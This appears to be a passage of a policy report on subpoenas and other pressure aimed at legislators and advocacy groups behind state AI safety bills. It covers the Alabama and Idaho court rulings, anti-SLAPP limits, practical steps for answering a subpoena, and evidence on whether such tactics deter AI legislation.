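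In 2022, Alabama banned puberty blockers, hormones and surgery for transgender minors. Eagle Forum of Alabama, a conservative advocacy group, and the bill's sponsors had asked Eric Johnston of the Southeast Law Institute to help research and draft it, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Eagle Forum fighting DOJ subpoena over bill targeting trans medical treatment ban*. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit against the law and subpoenaed Eagle Forum and the Southeast Law Institute that August.

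The department asked each group for eleven categories of documents. These included drafts, the materials the groups had used to write them, their policy goals and strategies, and their communications with the legislature, the governor's office and other advocacy groups. It also asked for meeting minutes, polling data, speeches, newsletters and social media posts. The groups had already published some of this material, so the department could have read it without a subpoena.

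Johnston argued that the documents had no bearing on legislators' intent, and that this intent did not affect whether the law was constitutional. Kristen Ullman, Eagle Forum's president, called the subpoena "a shot across the bow" of everyone who takes part in lawmaking. Tabitha Isner, vice chair of the Alabama Democratic Party, replied, "They want to play in the big leagues ..." She said people who write a law should expect to defend it.

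Isner's argument is a good reason for Eagle Forum to answer questions about the bill in public, but it doesn't show that a court needed the group's polling or private emails to decide whether the law was constitutional.

A week before the hearing, the Justice Department narrowed its demand to the medical studies cited in the law's findings. In *Judge Rebukes Biden DOJ for 'Overbroad, Burdensome' Subpoena of Conservative Group*, a commentary sympathetic to Eagle Forum, von Spakovsky and Smith (2022) report that Judge Liles Burke described the narrower demand as "1%" of the original.

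Burke quashed both subpoenas on October 24 (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama, *Opinion & Order*, 2022). He thought the documents were unlikely to help him decide whether the law was constitutional. Producing them would also have meant reviewing thousands of documents, and both groups relied almost entirely on volunteers and had a lawyer working for free. He therefore didn't need to decide whether any privilege applied. The department could still send a much narrower subpoena.

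Burke later stopped another round of subpoenas, to Eagle Forum and the Alabama Citizens Action Program, according to 1819 News' *Federal judge stops another round of subpoenas for conservative groups' communications*.

If a company demanded everything an AI safety group had written about a bill, the group could cite Burke's 2022 decision. But the decision doesn't bind other judges, and Burke noted that the Justice Department had offered no evidence or argument in that case to rebut the groups' complaints. A company would probably be better prepared. It could also point out that a group with paid staff and an outside law firm can search its files more easily than volunteers can.

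### The subpoena to Right to Life of Idaho

The Idaho case began with equally broad requests but went further. In September 2025, before they subpoenaed Representative Ehardt, the challengers of Idaho's abortion law subpoenaed Right to Life of Idaho and its national parent, the National Right to Life Committee. Bopp and Maughon (2025), lawyers for both, quoted the requests in their letter of objection. The challengers wanted:

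- all documents that the groups had exchanged with legislators about two bills that led to the law
- all documents relating to those bills, including meeting notes and memos
- all documents that the two groups had exchanged with each other about the bills
- all documents about "Abortion Trafficking Legislation," including drafts
- all materials exchanged with state agencies or government employees about the bills.

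The requests went back to January 2021, more than two years before a legislator introduced the first bill. After the groups objected, the challengers said they weren't seeking membership information, internal deliberations or strategic plans.

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Order* (2025), issued on December 19, Judge Grasham granted part of the remaining request for Right to Life of Idaho's documents. The group had argued that the harm from disclosure was "self-evident," but Grasham wanted evidence, and the group hadn't supplied a privilege log, a list describing each document it was withholding. She told it to produce what it had sent to legislators or their staff but let it keep its internal papers, because a draft that no legislator received couldn't show why the legislature had passed the law.

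The group also argued that it was not a party to the lawsuit. Grasham answered that it had been involved with the law itself, since it had testified and lobbied for the bill. She therefore gave it less of the extra consideration she would normally give a non-party. A court could treat an outside group that helps draft an AI bill the same way.

Right to Life of Idaho asked the Ninth Circuit to step in, according to Georgetown Law's *Right to Life of Idaho, Inc. v. District Court*. In February it also returned to Grasham with a privilege log covering more than 600 pages of texts and emails with legislators and three of their staff about arranging meetings, drafting the bill and answering criticism. In a new declaration, the group's president, Emily Naugle, explained who would react to disclosure and how. For instance, she expected legislators to be less willing to talk to the group and donors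 to hesitate before supporting it.

This time Grasham quashed the subpoena, in an April 7 ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Order* (2026). She found that the group had now shown a possible First Amendment harm. The messages were still highly relevant to the right-to-travel claim, but the challengers hadn't tried a less intrusive route, such as a public records request to the legislature. They had objected that this would be slow, costly and incomplete, but Grasham didn't think that was reason enough to skip it.

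Grasham's ruling was narrower than Bopp announced. He said the court had found that the First Amendment shields groups like his client from having to release their communications with legislators. But Grasham expressly didn't decide whether any particular document was privileged, and she let the challengers return to court if they couldn't get the information another way. She also extended the deadline for this part of discovery to June 1.

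The national group had won in Washington, D.C., by early February. Bopp (2026) said in a press release, *Federal Court Halts Attempt to Compel National Right to Life's Internal Advocacy*, that the judge had accepted both the group's First Amendment objection and its argument that the documents were irrelevant. According to Payne (2026), in *DC Circuit To Hear Appeal On Idaho Abortion Law Subpoena*, the challengers appealed, and by March they were asking the D.C. Circuit to order the group to hand over its communications with Idaho legislators.

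The groups in Alabama and Idaho are conservative, unlike most of the organizations that promote AI safety bills. In Idaho, abortion-rights advocates asked for the private lobbying messages. But the rules don't depend on a group's politics, so an AI safety group could rely on both decisions. Some liberal organizations defend these protections for their opponents. The American Civil Liberties Union, for example, supported the anti-abortion centers in *First Choice*, according to Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026).

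### Why anti-SLAPP laws rarely stop a subpoena

A SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, is a weak lawsuit brought mainly to punish or silence a critic. Most states have a law that lets the critic end such a case early. Under California's law, the defendant first shows that the claim arises from protected speech or petitioning. The plaintiff must then show that the claim has enough merit to continue. Discovery normally stops while the judge decides, and a plaintiff who loses must pay the critic's legal fees.

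If an AI company sued Encode for defamation in a California court over its campaign for SB 53, the statute would give Encode a strong way to respond. The statute helps much less when Encode receives a subpoena in a lawsuit between OpenAI and Musk, because there is no claim against Encode for a judge to dismiss.

State protections are also limited in federal court, where federal rules govern subpoenas and the Ninth Circuit doesn't apply California's anti-SLAPP statute to federal claims. Several other federal appeals courts won't apply such state statutes at all.

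### What Noerr-Pennington protects

The *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine protects people from liability for petitioning the government. It is named after the 1961 *Noerr* decision on the railroads' publicity campaign and *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), which applied the same rule to lobbying executive officials. Both were antitrust cases, but courts now apply the doctrine to other kinds of claims too. It doesn't cover a "sham," in which someone uses a government process only to harm a rival and doesn't care about the result.

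A company that lost business because of SB 53 therefore couldn't normally win damages from Encode for lobbying for the bill. But protection from liability doesn't make the lobbying secret. In *Pennington*, the Supreme Court said a trial judge could admit evidence of lobbying if it helped to explain the purpose of other conduct. A party could use that reasoning to ask for a group's messages to legislators as evidence about other conduct.

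The doctrine can also protect the company that sent the subpoena, because going to court is a form of petitioning. In *Freeman v. Lasky, Haas & Cohler* (2005), the Ninth Circuit used it to bar a lawsuit over alleged misconduct in discovery. If Encode had sued OpenAI for trying to intimidate it, OpenAI could have raised the same defense, and Encode would have had to show that the subpoena was a sham.

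### Proposals for reform

Most proposals would strengthen protection against lawsuits. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for states, approved the Uniform Public Expression Protection Act in 2020, and about a dozen states had adopted versions of it by 2025. In December 2024, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Kevin Kiley and Senator Ron Wyden proposed a federal anti-SLAPP law, the Free Speech Protection Act. The bill expired when that Congress ended a month later.

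Neither the uniform act nor the federal bill would do much for a group in Encode's position. The uniform act applies to claims against the person who spoke, and the federal bill was also mainly about dismissing weak lawsuits. States can't fix the problem on their own because they don't write the rules for federal discovery.

The District of Columbia's anti-SLAPP law contains a possible model. It lets some people file a special motion to quash when a party to a lawsuit over their advocacy tries to learn their identity. Congress could create a similar motion for non-parties who receive demands for their communications about legislation. It could require the party making the demand to show a specific need first, and to pay the group's legal fees if it failed to show one.

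Like legislative privilege, such a law could keep evidence from civil rights plaintiffs and from challengers like those in Idaho. An exception for cases that depend on legislative intent would help them, but lawyers could exploit it as easily as they could exploit a similar exception to legislative privilege.

### Two requests compared

OpenAI's subpoena to Encode included requests for all the group's documents about SB 53 and for records of any donation from Musk. A judge would probably have treated the two requests very differently.

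| What the judge would consider | Every document about the bill | Payments from one named person |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Little, unless the lawsuit depends on why legislators acted | High, if a claim depends on whether that person paid for the group's campaign |
| Burden | The group must search emails, texts, notes and drafts | The group must check its donation records |
| Other sources | The legislature's published record and public records requests | The named person, especially if that person is a party |
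| First Amendment harm | Exposes strategy, allies and private talks with legislators | Exposes one donor at most |
| Likely result | The judge quashes the request or narrows it sharply | The group has to answer, perhaps under a confidentiality order |

The lawsuit between OpenAI and Musk didn't depend on why California's legislature was considering SB 53, so the request about the bill would probably have failed on relevance alone. The same request would have had a better chance in a lawsuit claiming that legislators wrote SB 53 to favor a local company. Even then, a judge following Grasham's approach would let Encode keep its internal notes private. The company seeking the documents would have to try public records first, and might get only the messages Encode had sent to legislators.

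The request about Musk's donations is much harder to resist. Encode could argue that OpenAI should get the records from Musk, but OpenAI could reply that he might not have records of money that reached Encode through someone else. A group can also answer easily if the person never gave it anything, because it can say so without naming any donors. If the request were for its full donor list, the group would have to identify everyone else to show that one person wasn't among them.

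## What should a legislative office or advocate do when a subpoena arrives?

Someone who receives a subpoena about a bill should keep every related document, call a lawyer the same day and work out the deadline for objecting. In a federal civil case, the deadline for a written objection is at most 14 days after service. A recipient with a good claim of privilege can still lose by raising it late or offering no evidence for it.

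### What kind of demand is it?

The first page of the document usually shows what kind of demand it is. Under Rule 45(a)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a federal civil subpoena must name the court and the case, and state what the recipient must do, when and where. It must also reprint the parts of the rule that explain how to object. Other kinds of demands follow different rules.

| Demand | Who sends it | How the recipient can resist |
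|---|---|---|
| Federal civil subpoena | A party to a lawsuit, usually through a lawyer | Written objection to a demand for documents, or a motion to quash |
| State civil subpoena | A party to a lawsuit in state court | Similar steps under the state's own rules and deadlines |
| Grand jury subpoena | Prosecutors investigating a possible crime | Motion to quash. State legislators' privilege is weak in federal criminal cases |
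| Congressional subpoena | A House or Senate committee | Negotiation with the committee. Courts rarely block these, and refusing can lead to prosecution for contempt |
| Public records request | Anyone, without a lawsuit | The government office applies the exemptions in the records law. A private group usually has no duty to answer |

### Saving documents and finding the right lawyer

*Subpoenas*, a guide for lawyers by Lender and Friedmann, lists a litigation hold among the critical first steps. This is an instruction to everyone involved to stop deleting anything that might be relevant. It should cover personal phones and private email accounts, and someone has to turn off disappearing messages. The office can wait to search the files until its lawyers have discussed the request with the other side.

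A legislator or aide should then tell the chamber's lawyers about the subpoena and ask who will handle the case. The Idaho attorney general's office could represent Representative Ehardt because both wanted to defend the state's abortion law. A legislator who wrote an AI bill might need a separate lawyer if the attorney general disliked the law, as Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, did.

An aide should ask whether the chamber's lawyer represents the aide personally or only the legislature. The aide can't decide alone whether to give up legislative privilege. In *Gravel*, the Supreme Court said an aide claims it on the legislator's behalf, and the legislator can overrule the claim. Former staff may need a lawyer too. In *DoorDash, Inc. v. City of New York*, a ruling by federal Magistrate Judge Stein, the companies wanted to question a former chief of staff as well as a current and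 a former council member.

An outside group needs its own lawyer. It should also quickly notify any legislator whose messages it holds, because the legislator may want to claim privilege over those copies. The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (2025) argued in the lawsuit over California's congressional map that neither it nor Paul Mitchell, who drew the map, could waive legislators' privilege.

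### Service and written objections

Anyone aged 18 or over who isn't a party to the lawsuit can serve a federal subpoena by delivering a copy to the person it names. If it demands testimony, the server normally also has to provide one day's witness fee and travel costs. Under Rule 45(c)(2), a subpoena can require documents to be produced only within 100 miles of where the recipient lives, works or regularly does business in person. A mistake in service may be a reason to object, but the other side can often correct it and serve the subpoena again.

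These rules may soon change. In a September 2026 report, a rules committee recommended that the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policymaking body, allow testimony subpoenas to be served by mail or courier if the sender can confirm receipt, or left at the witness's home with a suitable person who lives there. Witnesses would normally get at least 14 days' notice. Esquire Solutions, in *Proposed Rule 45 Amendments Clarify Subpoena Power Over Distant Witnesses*, expected the changes to take effect in December 2027 if approved.

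If the subpoena demands documents, the recipient can send a written objection to the lawyer who issued it, without filing anything in court. Potter Anderson's *The Basics of Responding to Third-Party Subpoenas in Federal Court* lists privilege, relevance, and the burden or expense of complying as the usual grounds. Under Rule 45(d)(2)(B), the recipient must serve the objection before the compliance date or 14 days after the subpoena is served, whichever comes first.

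A recipient who objects on time can withhold the disputed documents, as Encode did with OpenAI's subpoena, unless a court orders otherwise. The other side can file a motion to compel at any time, though the lawsuit's schedule may limit how long it can wait.

A written objection isn't enough to avoid testifying, and a witness has to file a motion to quash instead, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Filing an objection or a notice of intent*. It can be unclear whether a subpoena demands testimony. Ehardt (2025), in *Non-Party Idaho State Representative Barbara Ehardt's Motion to Quash Third Party Subpoena*, said it wasn't clear whether the challengers wanted a deposition. Her lawyers assumed they did and asked the court to cancel the whole subpoena.

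### Motions to quash and the evidence they need

Under Rule 45(d)(3), a judge must cancel or narrow a subpoena that imposes an undue burden, demands privileged material, leaves too little time or requires compliance too far away. The recipient files a motion to quash in the federal district where the subpoena requires compliance, which may not be where the lawsuit is. That judge can transfer the motion to the judge handling the lawsuit if the recipient agrees or the circumstances are exceptional.

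The location can affect the result. For example, two judges initially ruled differently on similar subpoenas involving Right to Life of Idaho and its national parent.

Filing a motion doesn't automatically excuse a witness from appearing. The lawyer should ask the other side to postpone the date, or ask the judge to suspend the subpoena. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Scheduling Order* (2025), Ehardt's documents were due on December 18, so her lawyers requested a fast ruling. The court suspended enforcement while it considered her motion.

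Rule 45(e)(2) requires a recipient who withholds documents as privileged to say so and describe them. Lawyers usually do this in a privilege log, which lists each document's date, sender, recipients and general subject without revealing its privileged contents. An entry might read "July 9, email from advocate to aide, proposed wording for reporting deadline, legislative privilege."

Someone who knows the facts should also sign a declaration explaining the harm disclosure would cause. Right to Life of Idaho submitted its first declaration only with its reply brief. Judge Grasham considered it anyway in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Subpoena Related Order* (2025), but told everyone in the case to file supporting material with their opening briefs from then on. The group later won with a detailed log and a more specific declaration.

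A judge who can't decide from the log may read the documents privately. In a dispute over an Arizona voting law, the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona's *Order Partially Granting Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel* (2023) called for a private review of 196 documents. Legislators had exchanged 38 of them with outsiders, and the rest were internal.

If the recipient of a subpoena accidentally hands over a privileged email, they should immediately notify the other side and explain why they consider it privileged. Under Rule 45(e)(2)(B), the other side must then return, destroy or set aside the email, and may not use it until the privilege claim is resolved.

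If the recipient has to produce sensitive documents, a judge can limit who sees them by issuing a protective order under Rule 26(c). For example, the order might let only a company's trial lawyers read an advocate's negotiating notes. The recipient must first try to agree on terms with the other side, then show a specific harm. Grasham denied Ehardt's request for a protective order because Ehardt proposed no terms and identified no specific harm that would remain once the subpoena was gone.

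### Who pays

If a lawyer who issues a subpoena breaks the duty to avoid undue burden, Rule 45(d)(1) requires the court to impose a suitable penalty, which can include the recipient's legal fees. But recipients often can't recover their costs even when they win. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho said Ehardt couldn't, partly because she had incurred little, if any, burden or expense.

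When a subpoena recipient who is not a party to the case objects and the court orders production anyway, the order must protect the recipient from "significant expense" caused by complying. In *Legal Voice v. Stormans* (2013), the Ninth Circuit held that $20,000 was significant for a women's rights organization ordered to produce documents about pharmacy rules. The party demanding the documents had to pay enough to make the organization's remaining costs insignificant, but the court refused to punish that party for issuing the subpoena.

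The cost of fighting a subpoena depends mainly on how many documents lawyers have to review and whether the case goes to a hearing or appeal, so the $20,000 figure is not a typical price. An objection letter is usually much cheaper than a motion supported by a log of hundreds of messages. A group should object before it starts a large search and keep invoices and records of staff time in case it can recover some costs.

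### When an appeal can start immediately

A non-party ordered to produce documents usually can't appeal right away. Traditionally, it has to disobey the order and appeal the contempt finding that follows. Some exceptions help legislators more than advocates.

In *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott* (2023), the Fifth Circuit let Texas legislators immediately appeal an order to disclose documents because a later appeal couldn't restore the privilege. Under *Perlman v. United States* (1918), a person whose privileged papers are held by someone else may also be able to appeal immediately, since the holder may not want to risk contempt to protect them. A senator might use that rule for emails held by an advocacy group, though some courts have since interpreted it narrowly.

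The recipient can also ask an appeals court for a writ of mandamus, an emergency order to the lower court, but these are hard to get. According to *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Second Motion of Non-Party Right to Life Idaho, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit refused one because the group seeking it hadn't shown a clear and indisputable right to it. If the party that issued the subpoena loses in a different district from the main lawsuit, it can usually appeal immediately because the court there has nothing left to decide.

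### California's and New York's subpoena rules

In California state court, a recipient can file a motion to quash the subpoena under section 1987.1 of the Code of Civil Procedure. Section 1987.2 lets the judge award legal fees if someone made or opposed the motion in bad faith or without substantial justification, or if the subpoena was oppressive.

New York gives a non-party 20 days after service to object to a demand for documents. The party making the demand must explain why it needs them and pay the non-party's reasonable production expenses. But a subpoena is hard to quash in New York. In *Kapon v. Koch* (2014), the state's highest court said the recipient has to show that the information is "utterly irrelevant" or that the demand clearly won't lead to anything legitimate. A recipient who loses can usually appeal immediately, unlike in federal court.

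California legislators can also invoke their exemption from civil process under Article IV, Section 14 of the California Constitution, which covers a session and the five days before and after it. In *Harmer v. Superior Court* (1969), legislators used it to resist both a lawsuit over a state commission's meetings and subpoenas for testimony and documents. The trial court refused to apply the exemption, so the legislators went straight to an appeals court, which ordered the trial court to stop. Justice Friedman held that the exemption applied to all civil cases, even those about a legislator's personal affairs.

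It's less clear how long the protection lasts today. California Globe notes that the legislature convenes its regular session on the first Monday of December in even-numbered years. The session formally ends on November 30 two years later. If "session" means that entire period, the five days of protection before and after it cover the short gap between sessions, and nobody could ever serve civil process on a sitting member. A court might reject that reading, since *Harmer* predates two-year sessions and Friedman acknowledged that such an immunity could sometimes deny a person due process.

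A member still shouldn't ignore the papers, because moving to quash is safer. *6-07/650.00 Legislators*, from the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, describes the restriction for deputies, but a private process server might not know about it.

The clause mentions only members. An aide could argue that a subpoena to the office's staff distracts the legislator just as much, but shouldn't miss a deadline on the assumption that a court will agree. An outside drafter can't claim this protection.

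Like the state's other protections for legislators, the clause probably wouldn't control a federal lawsuit over a federal claim. Arizona has a similar rule, set out in the Arizona Legislature's *Privilege from arrest; civil process*, but challengers of its voting law still served federal subpoenas on three sitting senators during the session in April 2022. The judge had to decide whether legislative privilege protected the documents. A federal judge can still consider the legislative calendar when setting a deadline.

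New York's protection is weaker. Its statute, *Exemption of members and officers from arrest* (New York State Senate, 2014), protects members from arrest in most civil cases during a session and for 14 days before and after it, but doesn't mention subpoenas. Courts have consistently held that a subpoena isn't an arrest, according to *Deschler's Precedents, Volume 2*, a guide to congressional practice. Those rulings concerned members of Congress, but a New York court would have good reason to read the state's similar wording the same way.

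### Public records requests for the same papers

Even if a court quashes a subpoena, someone can still file a public records request. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho suggested this to the challengers of the abortion law.

California's Legislative Open Records Act generally exempts preliminary drafts, the correspondence of legislators and their staff, and records held by the Office of Legislative Counsel. But the exemptions for drafts and correspondence don't cover everything in a committee's official file on a bill, so a letter that an advocate sends to the committee may become public even if a similar email to the bill's author doesn't. The California Public Records Act, which covers the executive branch, exempts the governor's office correspondence, but emails held by another state agency may be easier to get.

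Under New York's Freedom of Information Law, state agencies must release their records unless an exemption applies, but the legislature has to release only certain categories, including bills, amendments, sponsors' explanatory memos, and transcripts of public sessions. Private drafts and emails about the RAISE Act would generally fall outside those categories. The governor's office counts as an agency, so its copies of messages with legislators could be easier to obtain.

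A legislative office that receives such a request should send it to the chamber's records officer and keep the files. It should also tell any lawyer handling a related subpoena, so that the office doesn't release a document in one process while claiming privilege over it in the other.

### A worked example

Suppose a company challenging an AI law serves a federal subpoena on a California senator's aide on August 5, demanding drafts and emails by August 25.

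| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| August 5 | The office saves its files and sends the subpoena to the chamber's lawyers |
| August 6–18 | The lawyers confirm who represents the aide, ask whether the senator claims privilege, and prepare objections |
| August 19 | This is the deadline for written objections, 14 days after service |
| August 20–25 | The two sides discuss a narrower request. The aide doesn't have to produce the disputed documents on August 25 |
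| September 8 | The company files a motion to compel |
| About October 13 | The judge rules, if the court works as quickly as it did on Ehardt's motion |

August 19 comes before the compliance date, so it is the deadline for objecting. If the company had demanded the documents by August 12, the aide would have had to object before then. The rule uses the word "before," so a cautious lawyer would send the objection a day early. If the company also wanted testimony on August 25, the aide would need to file a motion to quash before that date.

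Expecting a ruling in October is optimistic. The ruling on Ehardt's motion came 35 days after she filed it and 45 days after the subpoena was served. In the Arizona voting case, challengers served the first subpoenas on legislators in January 2022, and the judge was only starting to review the documents 18 months later. In August 2023 the challengers subpoenaed outsiders who had written to the legislators, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel* (2024) came in October 2024.

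If a magistrate judge orders the aide to produce the drafts, the aide's lawyers normally have 14 days to ask a district judge to review the decision. They may also need to ask the court to suspend the order, since requesting review doesn't do so automatically.

### Common mistakes

Paul Mitchell's response to a subpoena in the California map case shows how a broad claim of legislative privilege can backfire. His lawyer first raised the privilege on the morning of his deposition, nine days after Mitchell received the subpoena. He offered no documents or privilege log before the next court hearing, and said producing them would take weeks.

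The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California ordered Mitchell to start producing nonprivileged documents immediately and to supply a log. It doubted that legislative privilege could cover everything he had done before July 2, 2025, when he first contacted state legislators about redistricting. It also rejected his First Amendment claim because he hadn't shown any likely harm. Two days later, a DCCC brief said he had produced 3.4 gigabytes of nonprivileged material. His position would have been stronger if he had produced those files earlier and claimed privilege only over messages connected with legislators' work.

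Other common mistakes are easier to avoid:

- Missing the deadline. A court may treat late objections as waived, though judges sometimes excuse a short delay or an extremely broad subpoena.
- Deleting messages. Deliberately destroying evidence can be a crime, and even an automatic deletion setting can make an innocent office look as if it has something to hide.
- Sending drafts to people who don't need them. Each recipient is another person a company can subpoena, and some judges think sharing a draft with outsiders gives up the privilege.
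- Discussing a campaign and a bill in the same messages. If an aide texts an advocate about both an amendment and a fundraiser, lawyers may have to black out the protected part and hand over the rest.

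## Do these tactics deter legislators and their helpers?

Some Republican-led states have dropped or weakened frontier AI bills because of federal pressure. There is much less evidence that lawsuits, subpoenas or election spending have stopped anyone from writing such bills. OpenAI's subpoenas burdened small advocacy groups, but Encode kept working on SB 53 after receiving one.

### What would count as evidence

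A chilling effect occurs when fear of cost, exposure or retaliation deters people from lawful speech or official work. In the dispute over state AI laws, legislators might not introduce bills they would otherwise have written, or might weaken bills after introducing them. Outside groups might stop helping, and officials or aides might quit.

Deterrence is hardest to detect when a bill is never introduced, because there is no text, hearing or vote to examine. A legislator who dropped the idea has little reason to admit being afraid, and may have dropped it because of, say, a short session or a more urgent bill. Comparing states doesn't help much either, since Trump's December 2025 executive order applied to all of them at once.

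Weakened provisions are easier to find because legislatures publish each version of a bill, but the versions don't show why the author agreed to a change. How critics pressed for the change can help explain it. A letter that points out a bad definition gives the author a flaw to fix, while a threat to withhold broadband money puts the same pressure on the author whether or not the definition is good.

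Legislators may also leave their seats for reasons other than deterrence. Bores and Wiener ran for Congress, and Fiefia ran for the Utah Senate, all three seeking more influence over AI policy.

### Research on chilling effects

Researchers have measured chilling effects best where many people do the same thing often. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. After newspapers revealed the National Security Agency's online surveillance in June 2013, views fell by roughly 20 to 30 percent, depending on the method, even though nobody had threatened the readers. There are too few state AI safety bills for that kind of analysis.

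In a 2017 study, Penney asked about 1,200 American internet users how they would react to several hypothetical situations. Receiving a personal legal notice was among those they said would deter them most. A subpoena delivered to someone's home is also a personal legal demand, so Calvin's and Johnston's complaints are plausible. But Penney's respondents were ordinary people predicting their own behavior. Legislators usually have publicly paid lawyers, and professional advocates expect some conflict.

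George Pring and Penelope Canan, the University of Denver professors who coined the term SLAPP, studied 228 lawsuits against people who had spoken out on public issues. The people sued won about three-quarters of the cases that had ended, but the average case took around three years. The professors had picked lawsuits that looked like attacks on public participation, so their figures don't describe lawsuits in general. Being subpoenaed as a non-party is also usually much less of a burden than being sued.

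Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed a survey about AI to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 for *How New Issues Become Polarized*. They got responses from 129 offices in 44 states, a rate of about 2%. They asked what legislators knew about AI and how they wanted to regulate it, but not whether anyone had intimidated them. The survey also took place years before the subpoenas and the super PACs.

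In the same study, Jacobson and colleagues concluded from case studies of Idaho, Colorado and Illinois that early AI bills won support from both parties partly because neither had a settled position. They also concluded that bipartisan support became harder to win as lobbying grew more coordinated and legislators moved from general principles to stricter rules. Some later bills would probably have stalled for those reasons even without threats.

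### How many AI bills states have passed

Trackers define an AI bill differently, so their counts can't be compared directly. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from the tracking firm MultiState, covers 2024 and 2025. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) gives New York University's count of enacted laws. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the startup advocacy group Engine, gives the estimate of bills introduced in 2026.

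| Period | Bills introduced | Laws enacted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 634 | 99 | *2025 State of State AI Policy* |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | *2025 State of State AI Policy* |
| 2025, to July 1 | Not given | 121 | Brennen |
| 2026, to July 1 | Not given | 109 | Brennen |
| 2026 session | More than 1,500 | Not given | Engine |

Legislators haven't stopped introducing AI bills. MultiState counted nearly twice as many in 2025 as in 2024. The share that became law fell from about 16% to 12%, which could reflect either stronger opposition or a rise in bills with little chance of passing.

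Brennen's figures are better for judging the executive order's effect, because the same researchers counted up to the same date in both years. The number of laws fell by only a tenth, but the number of states that had passed one fell from 39 to 29. Ten of the 21 states without a new AI law were still in session, so the count of 29 was likely to rise.

Fear of losing broadband money does not seem to explain the drop. If it did, states with more at stake should have passed fewer laws. Before California passed a new AI law, states without one had an average of $921 million in broadband funding, against $742 million for those with one. Brennen calculated that a single California law would reverse the pattern, to $780 million for states without a law and $874 million for those with one, and California passed several that September. Party control made little difference either. About 61% of the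 states under full Republican control had passed an AI law, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control.

Deterrence may also not show up in the totals, because most of these laws put no duties on AI companies. Of the 144 laws in MultiState's 2025 count, 67 dealt with deepfakes and only 28 imposed specific requirements on private developers or users of AI. The total would barely change if legislators abandoned frontier safety bills altogether.

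Illinois was the only state to pass a full frontier safety law in 2026. Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protections, according to Brennen. Fourteen states, eight of them under full Republican control, passed laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. The executive order had said that Congress should leave state child safety laws alone, and most of the chatbot laws included protections for minors. Brennen thinks the order may have steered legislators towards such subjects, though he adds that chatbots would have drawn attention anyway.

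The technology industry doesn't seem to believe that states have been deterred. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) says that nearly every state in session had introduced AI legislation and that CCIA, a trade group, expected more in 2027. CCIA wants national rules, so it has an interest in emphasizing how much the states are doing.

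### Bills weakened by federal pressure

The clearest example is in Tennessee. On March 24, 2026, Senator Ken Yager, a Republican, told a committee that his bill on frontier models and companion chatbots was "dear to my heart." Two weeks later he supported an amendment that removed the frontier provisions. *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*, a MultiState newsletter, attributes the change to White House intervention.

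Two weeks is a short time for Yager to change his mind about half of his own bill, though the administration's arguments may have convinced him. Tennessee was also willing to regulate AI in general. According to Engine, it enacted a law that same session making it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support, among other things. That is far harsher than anything in SB 53. The legislature apparently dropped the rules that the White House opposed and went ahead with those it didn't.

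In Missouri, opponents of a broad AI liability bill warned that it could cost the state $900 million in federal broadband money. *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* also lists Nebraska, Florida and Utah as states where frontier bills stalled or changed after federal pressure. The Missouri warning looks more like deterrence than persuasion, because the threatened loss of money had nothing to do with how well the bill was written.

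Florida is harder to interpret. Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, promoted AI restrictions despite the White House's position, but they struggled in the House under Speaker Daniel Perez. Brad Carson of Public First told Bloomberg Government that legislative leaders "get cowed and intimidated," and gave Florida as an example. Perez said he would rather let federal regulators take the lead, and that preference, rather than intimidation, may explain why the restrictions struggled.

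Federal pressure also reached people who help legislators. Senator Ted Cruz investigated a nonprofit that had brought state lawmakers together to discuss AI, according to Pluribus News' *AI regulation faces mounting hurdles*.

Legislators who gave interviews mostly sounded defiant. In November 2025, Pluribus News' *State lawmakers gear up for AI regulation battles in ‘26* (2025) reported that they felt "even more emboldened" by the opposition. Fiefia told Bloomberg Government that the failure of his Utah bill hadn't discouraged him. But reporters tend to interview people who are still writing AI bills. Legislators who quietly gave up are less likely to be asked for an interview and would have less to gain from giving one.

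### When a narrower bill is a better one

Lobbying and criticism can change a bill without frightening anyone. Newsom gave reasons for vetoing SB 1047, an expert group studied the problem, and Wiener then wrote SB 53, which answered many of the objections. Wiener needed Newsom's signature, so he had a reason to make SB 53 weaker than SB 1047 in some ways even if nobody scared him.

After twice failing to pass a broad AI bill, Connecticut State Senator James Maroney, a Democrat, decided to concentrate on hiring and other employment decisions. He told Pluribus News that this was "a pragmatic approach" and that these were the protections "we can get now." Industry opposition had clearly influenced him, since he was trying to work out what could pass. But legislators do that on every subject, and a law limited to employment decisions may be easier to enforce than one covering every important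 decision a computer helps to make.

In Maryland, Senator Katie Fry Hester's bills on high-risk AI and companion chatbots stalled amid industry opposition. PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation* reports that she planned to try again with a proposal on children's chatbots, which she expected to do better because public opinion of technology companies had worsened. The opposition did not stop her from pursuing AI legislation, and her choice of a more popular subject could equally reflect caution or good political judgment.

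Lobbying is therefore the least convincing example of a chilling effect. It often weakens bills, and legislators may give up useful provisions to satisfy a powerful company, but they can still reject the company's arguments and hold a vote.

### Whether lawsuits discourage similar laws

Lawsuits against other states' AI laws don't appear to have deterred New York's legislators, who later advanced similar bills. After xAI sued over California's training-data law, New York advanced a nearly identical bill, according to Engine. In June 2026, two months after xAI and the Justice Department challenged Colorado's discrimination law, the New York Senate passed a similar bill and sent it to the Assembly.

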